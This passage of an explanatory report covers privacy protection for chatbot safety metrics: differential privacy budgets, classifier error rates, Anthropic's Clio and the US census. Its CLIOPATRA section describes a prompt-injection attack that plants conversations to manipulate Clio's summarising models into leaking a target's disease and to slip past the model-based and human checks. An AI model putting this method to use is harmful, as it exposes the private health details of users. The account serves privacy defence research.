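Parallel composition also lets the company divide each country's ε of 1 differently. Based on earlier releases, it could give 0.6 of a small country's budget to self-harm and very little to fraud and weapons, which it can't measure there anyway. The country's self-harm error would fall from ±15 to ±5, or 25 percent.

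### The classifier's own errors

So far, the "true" count has meant the number of conversations the classifier flags. Suppose that 40 conversations actually ask for help with biological weapons, and that the classifier catches all of them but also flags 0.1 percent of harmless conversations. There are almost a million harmless conversations, so about 1,000 of them are flagged too. About 96 percent of the 1,040 flags are then false, and the privacy noise of ±15 is small compared with that error.

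The false flags also make changes hard to detect. If the real requests double, the count rises from 1,040 to 1,080. Chance variation between two weeks has a standard deviation of about 46, so the rise is 0.9 standard deviations, with or without the privacy noise of five metrics. For the doubling to reach three standard deviations, even in exact counts, the company would need fewer than 50 false flags a week, or a false-positive rate of about one in 20,000. Giving the weapons metric most of the privacy budget is a waste until the classifier is that accurate.

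If the company knows the classifier's error rates, it can correct the total. Let p be the true share of harmful conversations, TPR the share of them that the classifier catches (the true-positive rate), and FPR the share of harmless ones that it flags by mistake. The classifier then flags a share p̂ = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR of all conversations. Solving for p gives

p = (p̂ − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

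This is called the adjusted count method. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian tendencies in language models, uses it to correct for the mistakes of its automatic judge.

Suppose the classifier catches 90 percent of the real requests. It flags 36 of them and 1,000 harmless conversations, and the formula correctly estimates 40 real requests from the 1,036 flags. But if the true false-positive rate is 0.1 percent and staff believe it is 0.09 percent, the formula gives 151 requests. If they believe it is 0.11 percent, the formula gives −71. *AuAu* therefore resamples the labelled test data together with the results, so that uncertainty about the error rates widens the final range.

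For rare harms, measuring the error rates takes a great deal of hand labeling. To estimate a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent to within a tenth of its value, staff need nearly 400 false flags, so they would have to label almost 400,000 harmless conversations. Even then, the corrected weapons count could be off by more than 100. Getting it to within 10 would take tens of millions of labels.

The correction uses no privacy budget if the error rates come from separate data, because it only processes the published count. It increases the noise slightly, from ±15 to ±17 here, because the formula divides by TPR − FPR. If staff measure the error rates on the log itself, those rates also need noise and a share of the budget.

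Having people read the flagged conversations is much cheaper. A team could check all 1,036 in a week and publish a noisy count of the 36 confirmed requests. Reading a random 200 would turn up only about seven real requests and leave an error of ±24 in the estimated total, before any privacy noise. The drawback is that employees would read private conversations, most of them harmless.

### How accurate are language models as classifiers?

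Recent tests on real records have produced very different error rates. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) had a language model label conversations on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, as toxic or not. A validation step flagged likely mistakes for people to review. The researchers then checked 5,000 of the 122,883 conversations it had not flagged. Of the 4,800 labeled non-toxic, four were toxic, and of the 200 labeled toxic, seven were not. They estimate that 99.9 percent of the final labels are correct.

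That is a good result, but it applies to the labels after human review, and overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a classifier detects rare harms. In the example service, a classifier that never flagged anything would be 99.996 percent accurate on weapons requests.

*Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), which used language models to label incident logs from a UK police force, needed a much larger correction. The model found evidence of substance misuse in 12.8 percent of incidents, but the corrected estimate was 5.0 percent. A defensible estimate required repeated runs, review by a person who knew the field, and statistical adjustment. The study relied on one reviewer, so the 5.0 percent depends partly on that person's judgement, although the largest corrections came from errors that were not borderline. The paper concludes that the labels should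 not be trusted for individual cases.

Accuracy can vary as much within a single project. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) tested a classifier that sorted reported security incidents by type of risk. Its precision, the share of incidents placed in a category that belong there, ranged from 13 to 93 percent. It often confused attacks that expose a system's hidden instructions with attacks that override them, because many incidents involve both. The example service could easily have the same trouble with jailbreaks and fraud, and one correction for all five metrics would then be wrong for most of them.

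None of these data sets is a chatbot log. Chat logs may be harder to classify, since people who want help with a crime have a reason to disguise their requests, unlike police officers writing up incidents. Tamkin and colleagues report that Clio reconstructed the mix of topics in an invented data set with 94 percent accuracy, but topics are easier to identify than disguised intent. They also used Clio to look for kinds of conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged too often or too rarely, which takes less labelling to find the worst errors than labelling conversations at random.

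### One person among a million

No analysis of a private metric's published figures can reliably detect a single dangerous conversation. Any test for one has a detection rate of at most e^ε times its false alarm rate. At ε = 1, a test with a 5 percent false alarm rate detects the conversation at most 13.6 percent of the time.

Suppose one of 1,000 subscribers has sent a dangerous request, and the investigator runs the best possible test on each of them. At ε = 1 and a 5 percent false alarm rate, the test would flag about 50 innocent people and have at most a 14 percent chance of catching the sender. Catching the sender 95 percent of the time at the same false alarm rate would require an ε of at least ln(19), or about 2.9. Every reader of the figures could then run an equally strong test on any other conversation, including one about self-harm.

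*Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) discusses tasks in which an accurate result has to contain the signal that is meant to be private. The difficulty lies in the task, so no choice of ε removes it. The paper argues that adding differential privacy to such a task amounts to "privacy-washing".

The 14 percent limit applies to one conversation. If the guarantee covers only single conversations, a user who sends 100 fraud requests in a week can visibly raise the fraud count. Staff would have to open the log, which the company holds anyway, to tell whether the rise came from one person or 100. The limit therefore matters most for outside researchers, the public, and employees who are allowed to see only the private figures.

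### Tools that flag accounts

Companies use other systems to find the people or accounts behind misuse. On August 19, 2026, OpenAI previewed one, Private Safety Processing, for business customers with zero data retention, which means OpenAI does not keep their prompts or the model's answers after processing a request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that its existing checks under this arrangement look at each interaction separately and can miss users who probe the safeguards repeatedly, coordinate across accounts or disguise threats as routine research. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* quotes an OpenAI example of requests that each look like ordinary research but together suggest an attempted cyberattack.

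Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a consultancy's reading of OpenAI's technical guide, describes how the system works:

1. A safety classifier refers an interaction for further checking, or a sampling rule selects it.
2. The system encrypts the prompt and the answer and writes them to the customer's own cloud storage, where they stay for 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the record, not a copy.
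3. Automated systems examine related interactions together.
4. If they find a risk, OpenAI receives only the category and severity of the alert. The customer gets the full alert and can choose to share the conversations with OpenAI, for instance to appeal.

OpenAI makes an exception for images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material. It keeps these images for manual review because US law requires it to report such material. It began a phased rollout on September 22. The system does not cover consumer ChatGPT accounts.

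Anthropic pursued the same goal differently. It first required business customers of its most capable models to let it keep their data for 30 days, a policy that Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted with OpenAI's plan. In September, Anthropic announced a replacement that scans a rolling window of traffic in the customer's own storage for signs of weapons development, cyberattacks or stolen credentials. Anthropic argues in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that checking each interaction and then discarding it is not enough, because sophisticated misuse can stretch over many sessions and accounts. Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, reported in November that the scans take 15 minutes and run occasionally. Anthropic receives an alert too, but can't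 open the data behind it.

Neither company describes adding noise to the alerts, and noise would defeat their purpose. Like an exact count, an alert without noise is not differentially private for any ε. These systems instead protect customers by limiting who can read the conversations and how much each alert contains. Even when an alert contains only a category and a severity, OpenAI still learns that a particular customer's traffic looked like, say, an attempted cyberattack.

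False flags also do more damage in a system that acts on accounts. The company can correct a count by subtracting the 1,000 mistakes it expects, but it can't remove them from a list of accounts to suspend because it doesn't know which ones they are. When OpenAI announced its system, The Indian Express noted that the company had said little about how it would handle false positives beyond letting customers appeal. Anthropic says a human reviewer still adds value by confirming real misuse and clearing false alarms, and it leaves that job to the customer's staff.

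On consumer accounts, the provider acts on its own. Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* describes measures from November 2026 under which ChatGPT removes a conversation that it flags for attempts to sexualise children and suspends the user for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to the account being closed and the user being reported to the police. OpenAI also released a new image classifier that, in its own early tests, cut the number of images people had to review by 48 percent while finding about as much abuse. That roughly doubles the share of flagged images that contain abuse, which matters when a flag can lead to someone losing their account.

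The two kinds of tool can work in sequence. Tamkin and colleagues describe how Clio, by grouping similar conversations, revealed a network of automated accounts that no single conversation had exposed. The accounts were using the free version of Claude to write spam for search engines, and Anthropic banned them. Liu and colleagues hope that differentially private summaries could also help providers notice uses that break their safety policies. A network that produced thousands of similar conversations might well appear in such a summary despite the noise, although Urania lost many topics at small privacy budgets. The summary would show only that someone was producing spam on a large scale. To ban the accounts, the provider would still have to search the log for them, outside the differential privacy guarantee.

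## Is the formal guarantee worth its cost compared with aggregation rules alone?

Noise hides small harms, and Urania lost most of its topics at small privacy budgets. A company could avoid both problems by adding no noise and instead following rules to remove personal details, report only on groups of conversations, and drop small groups. Anthropic's tool for analysing Claude conversations, introduced as Clio in 2024 and now called Anthropic Insights, works this way. These rules leave no budget to divide, so asking more questions doesn't make each answer less accurate. But they provide no figure for how much all the published results reveal together.

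### Four safeguards and no noise

Like Urania, Clio condenses each conversation, groups similar ones and describes each group. Tamkin and colleagues built four safeguards into Clio:

1. The model that condenses a conversation has instructions to leave out private information.
2. The program drops any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
3. The model that describes a group has the same instructions as the first.
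4. Another model reads each description and removes the group if it finds private information.

Differential privacy is difficult to apply to Clio because Clio produces rich textual descriptions. Urania gets around this by having a model write the descriptions from noisy keywords alone, which makes them less detailed.

Clio keeps that detail and is cheap to run. Tamkin and colleagues found thousands of topics in a million conversations, and they estimated that analysing 100,000 conversations costs about $49. When they audited the results from 5,000 conversations, they found no private information in the group descriptions.

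Tamkin and colleagues expect each of Clio's four safeguards to catch what the others miss, which works only if the safeguards fail independently. If each one misses a tenth of the cases and the failures are independent, one case in 10,000 gets past all four, but if the same cases defeat every safeguard, one in ten does. Three of the four are language models that follow written instructions, so text that manipulates one may well manipulate the others. Tamkin and colleagues list correlated failures among the remaining risks.

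### How Anthropic and outside researchers have used it

Anthropic's safety staff use a different version of Clio, with no minimum group size and no final check. Staff can trace its results to individual accounts, and only a small number of authorised people may see these results. Anthropic's help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* also describes this version to users.

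Staff ran it after the October 2024 launch of a Claude model that could operate a computer, and again before that year's US elections, to look for misuse that nobody had predicted. Staff also found that Anthropic's safety classifiers had wrongly flagged requests for help with job applications and with the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. The classifiers had flagged only 31 percent of the conversations in a group about unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes. A company that adds noise to its metrics would also need a version like this to act against accounts, so the choice between noise and aggregation rules affects only the results that leave the safety team.

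*Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a spring pilot with three outside research teams: the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each team wrote its own questions, and Anthropic ran them on about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. METR's sample came from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic gave the teams only descriptions and totals for groups of conversations, and has since published these results.

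The Stanford team found that in more than half of conversations people gave Claude consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Early results from METR suggest that newer models save users more time. Anthropic could review the write-ups only for privacy, confidential information, misuse and accuracy. It altered or removed fewer than 5 percent of the groups in each study, mostly because they described how users got around its safeguards.

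Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes an outside privacy audit of the same data. Anthropic gave the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London the group descriptions, a list of the harms it wanted to prevent, and $1,000 of Claude credits. The lab had two weeks to identify a user or cause any of the listed harms, and it did neither. It did link one group to a popular open-source project, because the description repeated distinctive phrases from that project's software. Anthropic doesn't count this as a privacy violation, since the link identifies no person or organisation, but it plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per group.

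The audit is good evidence that an outsider who reads only the published descriptions can't easily identify anyone, but the lab did not try to influence the data before Anthropic analysed it.

### An attack on a copy of Clio

In *CLIOPATRA*, a paper for NeurIPS 2026, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz attacked a copy of Clio that they ran themselves. They mixed invented medical conversations with real ones from WildChat and tried to learn the disease that each invented user had mentioned. Kairouz works at Google and worked on Urania, so he has a stake in the comparison, but the attack's success can be measured clearly without relying on anyone's judgement.

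The attacker needs several things:

- He knows the target's age, gender and at least one symptom, and has a list of 47 possible diseases.
- He knows which models the system uses and roughly how small a group it will publish.
- He can open enough accounts to plant conversations among those that the system analyses.
- He can read the published group descriptions.
- The target's conversation is in the analysed data.

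The planted conversations resemble the target's, so the program tends to group them together. They also contain text that manipulates the models into repeating what the target wrote. The minimum group size is meant to hide each person among many others, but if the minimum is 50, an attacker can plant 49 conversations that, with the target's, make a group large enough to publish.

The table shows results for 100 targets among 1,000 WildChat conversations. The attacker knew one symptom and answered only when he found a disease in a matching description. The last column shows how often a language model guessed correctly for the same targets without seeing Clio's output.

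| Models in the copy | Targets he gave an answer for | Answers that were correct | Correct by guessing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 65% | 98.4% | 20.0% |
| Llama | 20% | 100% | 20.0% |
| Gemma | 19% | 100% | 15.8% |
| Claude | 17% | 100% | 23.5% |

The headline figure of 65 percent comes from Qwen, for which nobody had tuned Clio's instructions. The Claude models are closer to the real system. Their 17 correct answers out of 17 are consistent with a true accuracy as low as 84 percent, which is still far better than guessing.

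The attack succeeds less often in larger data sets. When the attacker knew five symptoms and used the Claude models, the attack gave an answer for 26 percent of targets among 1,000 conversations, 8 percent among 10,000 and 2 percent among 100,000. Both answers in the largest test were correct. The pilot's samples were two and a half times as large as that test, so the rate there would probably be lower still. Annamalai and colleagues reply that exposing even a few people with certainty is a serious breach, because privacy has to hold for every user, not just the average one.

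The first safeguard was weak even before the attack, since Claude's condensed versions of the medical conversations still named the disease in 49 percent of cases and the gender in 53 percent. Across the four families of models, the attacker confidently extracted the disease from 163 groups, and the model doing the final check flagged none of them. It gave more than half of them the top privacy rating, on the grounds that the descriptions contained no names or places and that age and gender are common facts. But the combination of individually harmless facts pointed to one person. A stronger checking model did no better.

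The researchers also tried the attack on 100 invented conversations about programming and recovered the secret access key from 56 of them. However, the invented users had asked the chatbot to reproduce the key exactly, which made the attack easier.

Anthropic's own list of harms includes learning that an identifiable person has a serious medical condition, even though Clio's instructions mention names, addresses and phone numbers but not diseases.

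On his blog *Ted is writing things*, the privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines writes that people easily convince themselves that improvised protections work better than they do. He also notes that the Clio paper overlooked planted data entirely. At the start of the post, quoted in jmason.ie's *Research highlight* (2026), he says he had previously found Clio relatively reasonable and thought differential privacy might be overkill.

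### Leaks without an attacker

Descriptions can also leak without an attack. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) tested this with 3,000 invented conversations, 60 percent of which contained made-up email addresses, phone numbers or other unique strings. When the summaries quoted examples from each group, the summaries of 50 of the 52 groups containing such strings included at least one of them. No strings appeared after Mehta dropped groups of fewer than 25 conversations and removed text that matched the strings' patterns.

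This second result is weak evidence of how well the rules would work in practice. The removal step searched for the same kinds of string that Mehta had planted, so it would miss a description such as "the only midwife on the island". He also applied the two rules together, so the test can't show which one helped. The minimum group size probably did little, because a summary that quotes an email address reveals it whether the group has 20 members or 200.

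The rules cut the number of published groups from 54 to 32. Judging by the planted strings, the lost groups held only about 7 percent of the conversations, but a new kind of misuse would start in groups like those. CanaryBench does not test Clio, where the models are instructed to describe groups without quoting anyone. Mehta recommends never publishing quoted text and suggests differential privacy for counts and other numerical results.

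### Would the attack work on the real service?

Annamalai and colleagues told Anthropic about the attack before publishing it. Anthropic acknowledged the general risk, questioned how feasible the attack was, and said it was exploring better filters for sensitive content and tighter limits on access.

In August Anthropic argued in more detail that an attack using planted conversations is possible but would take effort far out of proportion to the reward. It publishes a study's time window only afterwards, so an attacker would not know when to plant the conversations or what the researchers were asking. The conversations would then have to get into a random sample of a very large volume of traffic, form a group above the minimum size, and pass both the automated check and a human reader.

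Annamalai and colleagues answer that the pilot weakens this argument, because outside researchers, and people they know, can learn a study's questions and timing in advance. Attackers already send chatbots very large numbers of conversations, so planting many is more plausible than it sounds. To get past human readers, Annamalai's team built a version of the attack whose output looked like an ordinary request for help with a paper. Fewer than 15 percent of the descriptions from that version contained the target's age, gender or symptoms, but whenever the attacker named a disease, it was correct.

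Anthropic says researchers never run the tool themselves, its staff review every study design, and it tries each study on WildChat first. Those steps would stop a researcher from hiding a malicious request in the questions, but not prevent a friend of the researcher from planting conversations with Claude during the weeks the study covers.

Anthropic's strongest argument is that it samples conversations at random. Suppose users have 100 million conversations in the window and Anthropic samples 250,000, or one in 400. The attacker must plant about 20,000 conversations to get 49 into the sample, and the target's own conversation still has only a one in 400 chance of being sampled, however many the attacker plants. Planting too many also backfires, because the model that describes a group reads only some of its members. When the researchers planted 1,000 conversations instead of 49, the chance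 that the model would read the target's conversation, if it was in the group, fell from 100 percent to 5 percent.

Sampling therefore protects a person with a single conversation well against an attacker who wants to learn about that conversation. It is less reassuring for the 250,000 conversations in the sample. In formal terms, sampling one conversation in 400 gives ε = 0 with a δ of 0.0025, which is the lottery from the first section. The protection is much weaker if the attacker will accept any victim or if the target has hundreds of conversations.

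### What a large ε guarantees

Differential privacy protects against planted conversations without any special defence, because its guarantee applies to every possible log, including one in which the attacker wrote all but one of the conversations. It limits what the attacker can learn about the remaining conversation however the attack works, but the limit may be too weak to give useful protection.

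Annamalai and colleagues also ran their attack on a simplified Urania at total ε values of 25 and 50, with a δ of 0.00001. To make the test hard for Urania, they left out its minimum group size and put every possible disease on its keyword list. These are the percentages of the attacker's answers that were correct:

| System | Qwen | Gemma | Llama | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urania, ε = 25 | 51 | 15 | 35 | 48 |
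| Urania, ε = 50 | 100 | 71 | 58 | 65 |
| Clio | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

At ε = 25 the attacker can no longer trust his answers, because the noise often makes the wrong disease rank first. In a different test, a model that guessed from five known symptoms was right 53 percent of the time, so at ε = 25 the attack may add little to an informed guess. At ε = 50 the attack clearly works again for some models. The researchers don't report how often the attacker gave an answer against Urania, so the number of victims is unknown.

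The formal guarantee at ε = 25 is too weak to explain the good result. It allows a published result to multiply an attacker's odds by up to 72 billion, enough to make almost any suspicion nearly certain. The protection came from the noise in this particular attack, and a simple model shows how.

Suppose a group contains the target's conversation, which mentions one disease, and planted conversations that mention none. Of the 47 disease counts, one is 1 and the other 46 are 0. The Laplace noise has a scale of 5/ε, as in Urania's keyword step. The attacker learns the disease if its noisy count is the highest of the 47.

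| ε for the keyword counts | Most that a result can multiply an attacker's odds by | Chance that the true disease comes out on top |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 148 | 6% |
| 10 | 22,000 | 16% |
| 25 | 72 billion | 78% |
| 50 | 5 × 10²¹ | over 99% |

A blind guess would be right 2 percent of the time. In the experiment, forming the groups used some of the privacy budget, which left less than the full 25 or 50 for the keyword counts. The measured results are roughly what this model predicts.

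At ε = 5 the attacker does much worse than the bound allows. But a company that relies on this gap is in the same position as Anthropic, with a system that resisted the attacks people tried but no proof that a better attack would fail. For example, if the system published a second set of keyword counts from the same group with fresh noise, the attacker could combine the two and do better. At ε = 1 the company doesn't need to test such attacks, because the bound rules out a strong result.

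Urania's keyword list also protects users at any value of ε, because an access key or email address can't appear in a description unless it is on the list. A company could add such a list to Clio without adding noise, though Clio's descriptions would lose much of their detail.

### How a stated guarantee can fail

The test assumed that each user has one conversation. For a user with ten, the bound would be 250 instead of 25. Clio's rules protect such users better than Urania's because Clio drops groups that come from only a few accounts. A company that publishes conversation-level results at a small ε, with no minimum number of users, may expose a heavy user whom Clio would have hidden.

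Mistakes in the mathematics also make the stated ε wrong, as with Urania's keyword step and several versions of the sparse vector technique. Even when the mathematics is correct, the software can break the guarantee. Ilya Mironov showed in 2012 that Laplace noise computed with ordinary floating-point numbers has gaps, so some published values are possible when the true count is 40 but impossible when it is 39. Anyone who sees such a value knows the true count was not 39, so the guarantee fails for every ε.

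Users can't see these errors in the published figures, and a company may sincerely claim ε = 1 for years while providing much weaker privacy. But other people can check a formal claim. Lyu and colleagues found the faults in the sparse vector technique by reading the proofs, without attacking anyone's data, and the repairs were usually small. Clio's safeguards have no formal guarantee, so the only way to show that they are too weak is to break them, as Annamalai and colleagues did.

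### The attacker to plan for

Both sides use the "motivated intruder" test from the UK's data protection regulator, in which a competent person tries to identify someone using any public resource. Anthropic assumes the intruder has the best available AI models and full knowledge of its method, but works only from what the company publishes. Annamalai and colleagues assume the intruder can also send conversations, since anyone can open an account. They argue that a company learns most from a privacy audit that assumes an attacker stronger than the most practical one.

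Anthropic's position seems reasonable for a single study with a secret window and a random sample. No one has shown the attack working on the live system, and an angry former partner has easier ways to learn about someone's illness. The position is weaker for regular monitoring. Anthropic argues that an attacker gains little by combining studies because each uses a different sample and period, and says it would reconsider if it allowed research that follows the same data over time. A weekly safety report comes close to that. Its questions and dates are public after the first issue, so an attacker knows what to plant and when, and a regular user may appear in every report.

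Anthropic also accepts that readers can sometimes work out a figure that it has suppressed. In its example, a group of 100 conversations shows 70 percent low frustration and 29 percent medium, so the remaining conversation must show high frustration. Anthropic treats this as a harm only if it leads to a fact about an identifiable person. Under differential privacy, the company wouldn't have to judge each case, because the noise on every count limits what subtraction can reveal.

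### The loss of detail to accept

How much accuracy the company loses by adding the formal guarantee depends on what it publishes. Suppose one of the pilot's studies had asked ten multiple-choice questions about each of its 250,000 conversations, with a total ε of 1 for a single conversation. Split evenly, that gives each question an ε of 0.1, and privacy noise would leave every count within about ±30 of its true value, or 0.012 percentage points. For an answer that 10 percent of conversations share, the study already has a sampling error of about ±0.12 points, ten times the error from privacy noise.

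If the researchers instead wanted a cross-table for each of the 45 pairs of questions, the error would rise to ±135 conversations, which would hide any combination rarer than about one in 2,000.

The minimum group size also hides rare harms. With a minimum of 50, the example service would publish four of its five counts exactly and suppress the 40 weapons requests. If it instead added noise and divided the privacy budget equally, it would publish all five, giving staff a rough figure for weapons requests. Raising the minimum to 500 for safety, as Anthropic may have to do in some form, would also suppress the 400 fraud conversations. For a list of known harms, the formal method can therefore be both safer and more informative.

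The formal guarantee is not worth the lost topics when staff need written descriptions of unexpected ones. Annamalai and colleagues name Urania's loss of topics as a main obstacle to adopting differentially private systems like it. Clio, which has no formal guarantee, would show staff thousands of groups, including some nobody had thought to ask about.

Clio's detailed results are less exact than they look. Anthropic tells researchers that two runs on the same data will produce different groups, that descriptions tend to overstate safety problems, and that they shouldn't use group sizes to measure how common a harm is. It recommends fixed categories for that purpose, and counts in fixed categories lose the least accuracy when a company adds noise to protect privacy.

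## Who sets the total budget and the shares?

A company that adds noise must also choose a total ε and divide it among its metrics. The formulas for optimal shares take the total and a weight for each metric as inputs, so they can't determine whether the example service should use ε = 1 or ε = 3, or whether fraud matters as much as self-harm. The best-documented example of making these choices is the 2020 US census, because the Census Bureau published its privacy-budget figures and explained how it reached them.

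### A committee and an accuracy target

At the US Census Bureau, the Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee set both the total privacy budget and the shares. *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues, 2022) describes this process for the redistricting data, the population tables that states use to draw voting districts. The privacy unit was one person's record, and the bureau used Gaussian noise and measured the privacy loss in ρ.

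The committee mostly looked for the smallest total that would meet an accuracy target. In at least 95 percent of areas, the largest racial or ethnic group's share of the population had to stay within 5 percentage points of its share in the actual count. Staff experimented on the 2010 census, since budget shares tuned on the 2020 records would have leaked information about those records. For each level of geography, from the nation down to the city block, they searched for the ρ that would meet the target if every other level were exact. Then they combined the levels from the top down, raising the ρ values until the target held again. This took about five months and gave a total ρ of 1.095.

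By then the bureau had been publishing test versions for more than a year. The first, described in the Census Bureau's *2010 Demonstration Data Products* (2019), had an ε of 6, with 4 for the population tables and 2 for housing. By late 2020 the tests covered only the redistricting data, at a ρ of 0.1885, or an ε of about 4.4 at a δ of one in ten billion. In April 2021 the bureau released one version at that ρ and another at a ρ of 1.095. According to *Developing the DAS*, it asked users to report by May 28 whether the data were good enough for their purposes and, if not, how much more accuracy they needed.

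On June 8 the committee chose a ρ of 2.63, which corresponds to an ε of about 18.2. At that ε, a published result can multiply an attacker's odds by up to 80 million.

### How the complaints moved the shares

The April settings suited redistricting, which needs accurate counts by race for small areas. The bureau's yearly population estimates need accurate counties and tracts (neighbourhoods of a few thousand people), and age matters more there than race. After April, staff and outside users pressed for accuracy in these other, mostly demographic uses. The committee raised the total and also moved the shares:

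| Level | Share of the budget for people, April 2021 (ρ = 1.05) | Final share (ρ = 2.56) | ρ for this level, April | ρ for this level, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nation | 5% | 3% | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| State | 15% | 35% | 0.16 | 0.90 |
| County | 8% | 11% | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| Tract | 5% | 17% | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| Block group | 17% | 31% | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| Block | 51% | 4% | 0.53 | 0.10 |

The state row looks odd because the bureau published each state's total population without noise. Almost all of the state share went to counting how many residents live in American Indian and Alaska Native areas and how many live in the rest of the state. This count used nearly a third of the whole privacy budget for data about people.

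The last row matters most for privacy. Suppose an attacker knows everything about a woman except which block of her neighbourhood she lives on. Moving her to another block in the same block group leaves every larger count unchanged, so only the block-level ρ protects her. In April, that ρ allowed a result to multiply the attacker's odds by about 1,900, while the final settings allow about 24. The protection of her address improved even though the total budget more than doubled, so anyone comparing the two versions by total ε would wrongly conclude that it had weakened.

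*Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022) explains that spreading the budget over the levels controls accuracy better than giving it all to the blocks and adding them up. The noise in a sum grows with the square root of the number of blocks, so a state total summed from 100,000 blocks would have about 300 times the error of one block.

### Was it accurate enough for small places?

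Many users had feared the early versions would be useless. Alabama sued to stop the new method but later dropped the case, according to Montana Public Radio's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), and states drew their districts from the noisy data.

When Abowd and colleagues ran the final settings on the 2010 census, county populations were off by an average of 1.75 people, and by 1.3 in counties with fewer than 1,000 residents. Block populations were off by an average of nearly 5 people, about a tenth of the average block's population. The program added an average of 2.7 people per empty block because it turned noisy counts into whole, non-negative numbers. This put about 525,000 people in 191,175 empty blocks, and because state totals were fixed, the program had to take them from elsewhere.

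So the complaints about small places were right about blocks but mostly wrong about the total population of small counties. A larger budget would have helped little, since raising ρ by 10 percent cut the errors by roughly 3 percent.

The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) credits the Census Bureau with listening to data users and raising the privacy budget for some figures. It also says that the larger budgets increased the risk of identification, and that nobody yet knows whether the added risk is acceptable.

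### A total over several products

After the redistricting data, the Census Bureau published a file on about 1,500 detailed racial and ethnic groups, with a ρ that it first put at 19.776. In *New Papers, Code, and Findings for 2020 Census Data Products* (2024), the bureau halved that figure to 9.888 after its researchers found a better proof, though the published data did not change. The redistricting data and this file have a combined ρ of about 12.5, or an ε of about 46, and further products add to it. The bureau measures overall protection by the combined ρ of all its releases, but the 2024 page does not give that total.

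The accounting also leaves out the figures that the bureau published exactly, including state populations and the number of housing units on each block. Abowd and colleagues point out that publishing a figure exactly amounts to giving it an infinite budget. The committee accepted that risk for state populations because the Constitution requires an actual count for dividing seats in Congress. A chatbot company that publishes an exact weekly count of conversations makes the same kind of exception, with much less risk.

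### When someone overrules the committee

In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce, which oversees the bureau, took the choice away by banning added noise in any new statistical product. Its order, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), requires the bureau to coarsen its figures instead, for instance by rounding them or merging groups, and lets it withhold them only as a last resort. The Census Project's *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (2026) reports that the bureau reads the ban as covering both differential privacy and the older practice of swapping records between areas. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) attributes the ban to users' worries that noise made the statistics less accurate and less trustworthy. Products already published stay as they are.

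The bureau now has roughly the same tools as Clio, namely broad categories and the removal of small groups. As with Clio, readers can sometimes work out a withheld figure by subtraction. Abowd and colleagues warn that a single value known from another source can undo an arbitrarily large part of a table's protection in this way.

The Association of Public Data Users' *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026) predicts that the order will lead to less privacy, less usable data, or both. John Abowd, who led the adoption of differential privacy as the Census Bureau's chief scientist, told NPR that coarsening is "guaranteed to reduce the level of detail drastically". Talking Points Memo's *A Critical Census Bureau Survey Is in Limbo* reported in November that the first results of the yearly American Community Survey had already come out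 six weeks late and that the next set had no release date.

### Facebook's data on shared links

Facebook set the total budget and the shares together with Social Science One, a group that arranges academic access to company data. They built a table of links posted on the platform, with the number of users who viewed, clicked, liked, commented on or shared each one. *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020) describes the table as a stopgap. The table's privacy unit is one action, such as one person's click on one link, and its privacy loss is measured in ρ.

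Each kind of action has its own amount of Gaussian noise because people take some actions far more often than others, such as viewing links more than sharing them. Someone who views k different links has a total privacy loss of k times the ρ of one view. *Exact Privacy Analysis of the Gaussian Sparse Histogram Mechanism* (2022) explains that the designers chose the noise so that a user more active than 99 percent of the others would still get a stated guarantee. If that user viewed 10,000 links and shared 100, views would need ten times as much noise as shares to give both the same total privacy loss.

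The remaining 1 percent get less protection, and the guarantee weakens with every further action. *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* argues that this is a principled compromise and better than publishing nothing, but recommends that companies using it keep working towards protecting all of a user's actions.

For big questions the data worked. *Uncovering the structure of the French media ecosystem* (2021) used them to estimate how popular news sources were on Facebook, and found the noise low enough for reliable results. Finer questions were harder. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024), a study of political segregation and news quality, lists several obstacles:

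- The table covers only links that users had shared publicly about 100 times, so a rumour in a small community never appears.
- Researchers see no individual users, and may miss a small group that spreads much of the low-quality news.
- Rates such as clicks per view become unreliable when the noisy denominator is small.
- Analysts who treat the noisy counts as exact get biased results, in directions that are hard to predict.

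The table has also contained occasional errors unrelated to the noise. Outside researchers can't easily catch them because they have no exact figures for comparison.

### Noise added in the browser

Google used *RAPPOR* (Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova, 2014) in its Chrome browser as an early private monitor of unwanted software. RAPPOR needed no trusted curator because it was built on randomised response, the method of the local model, in which a device sometimes reports a false answer.

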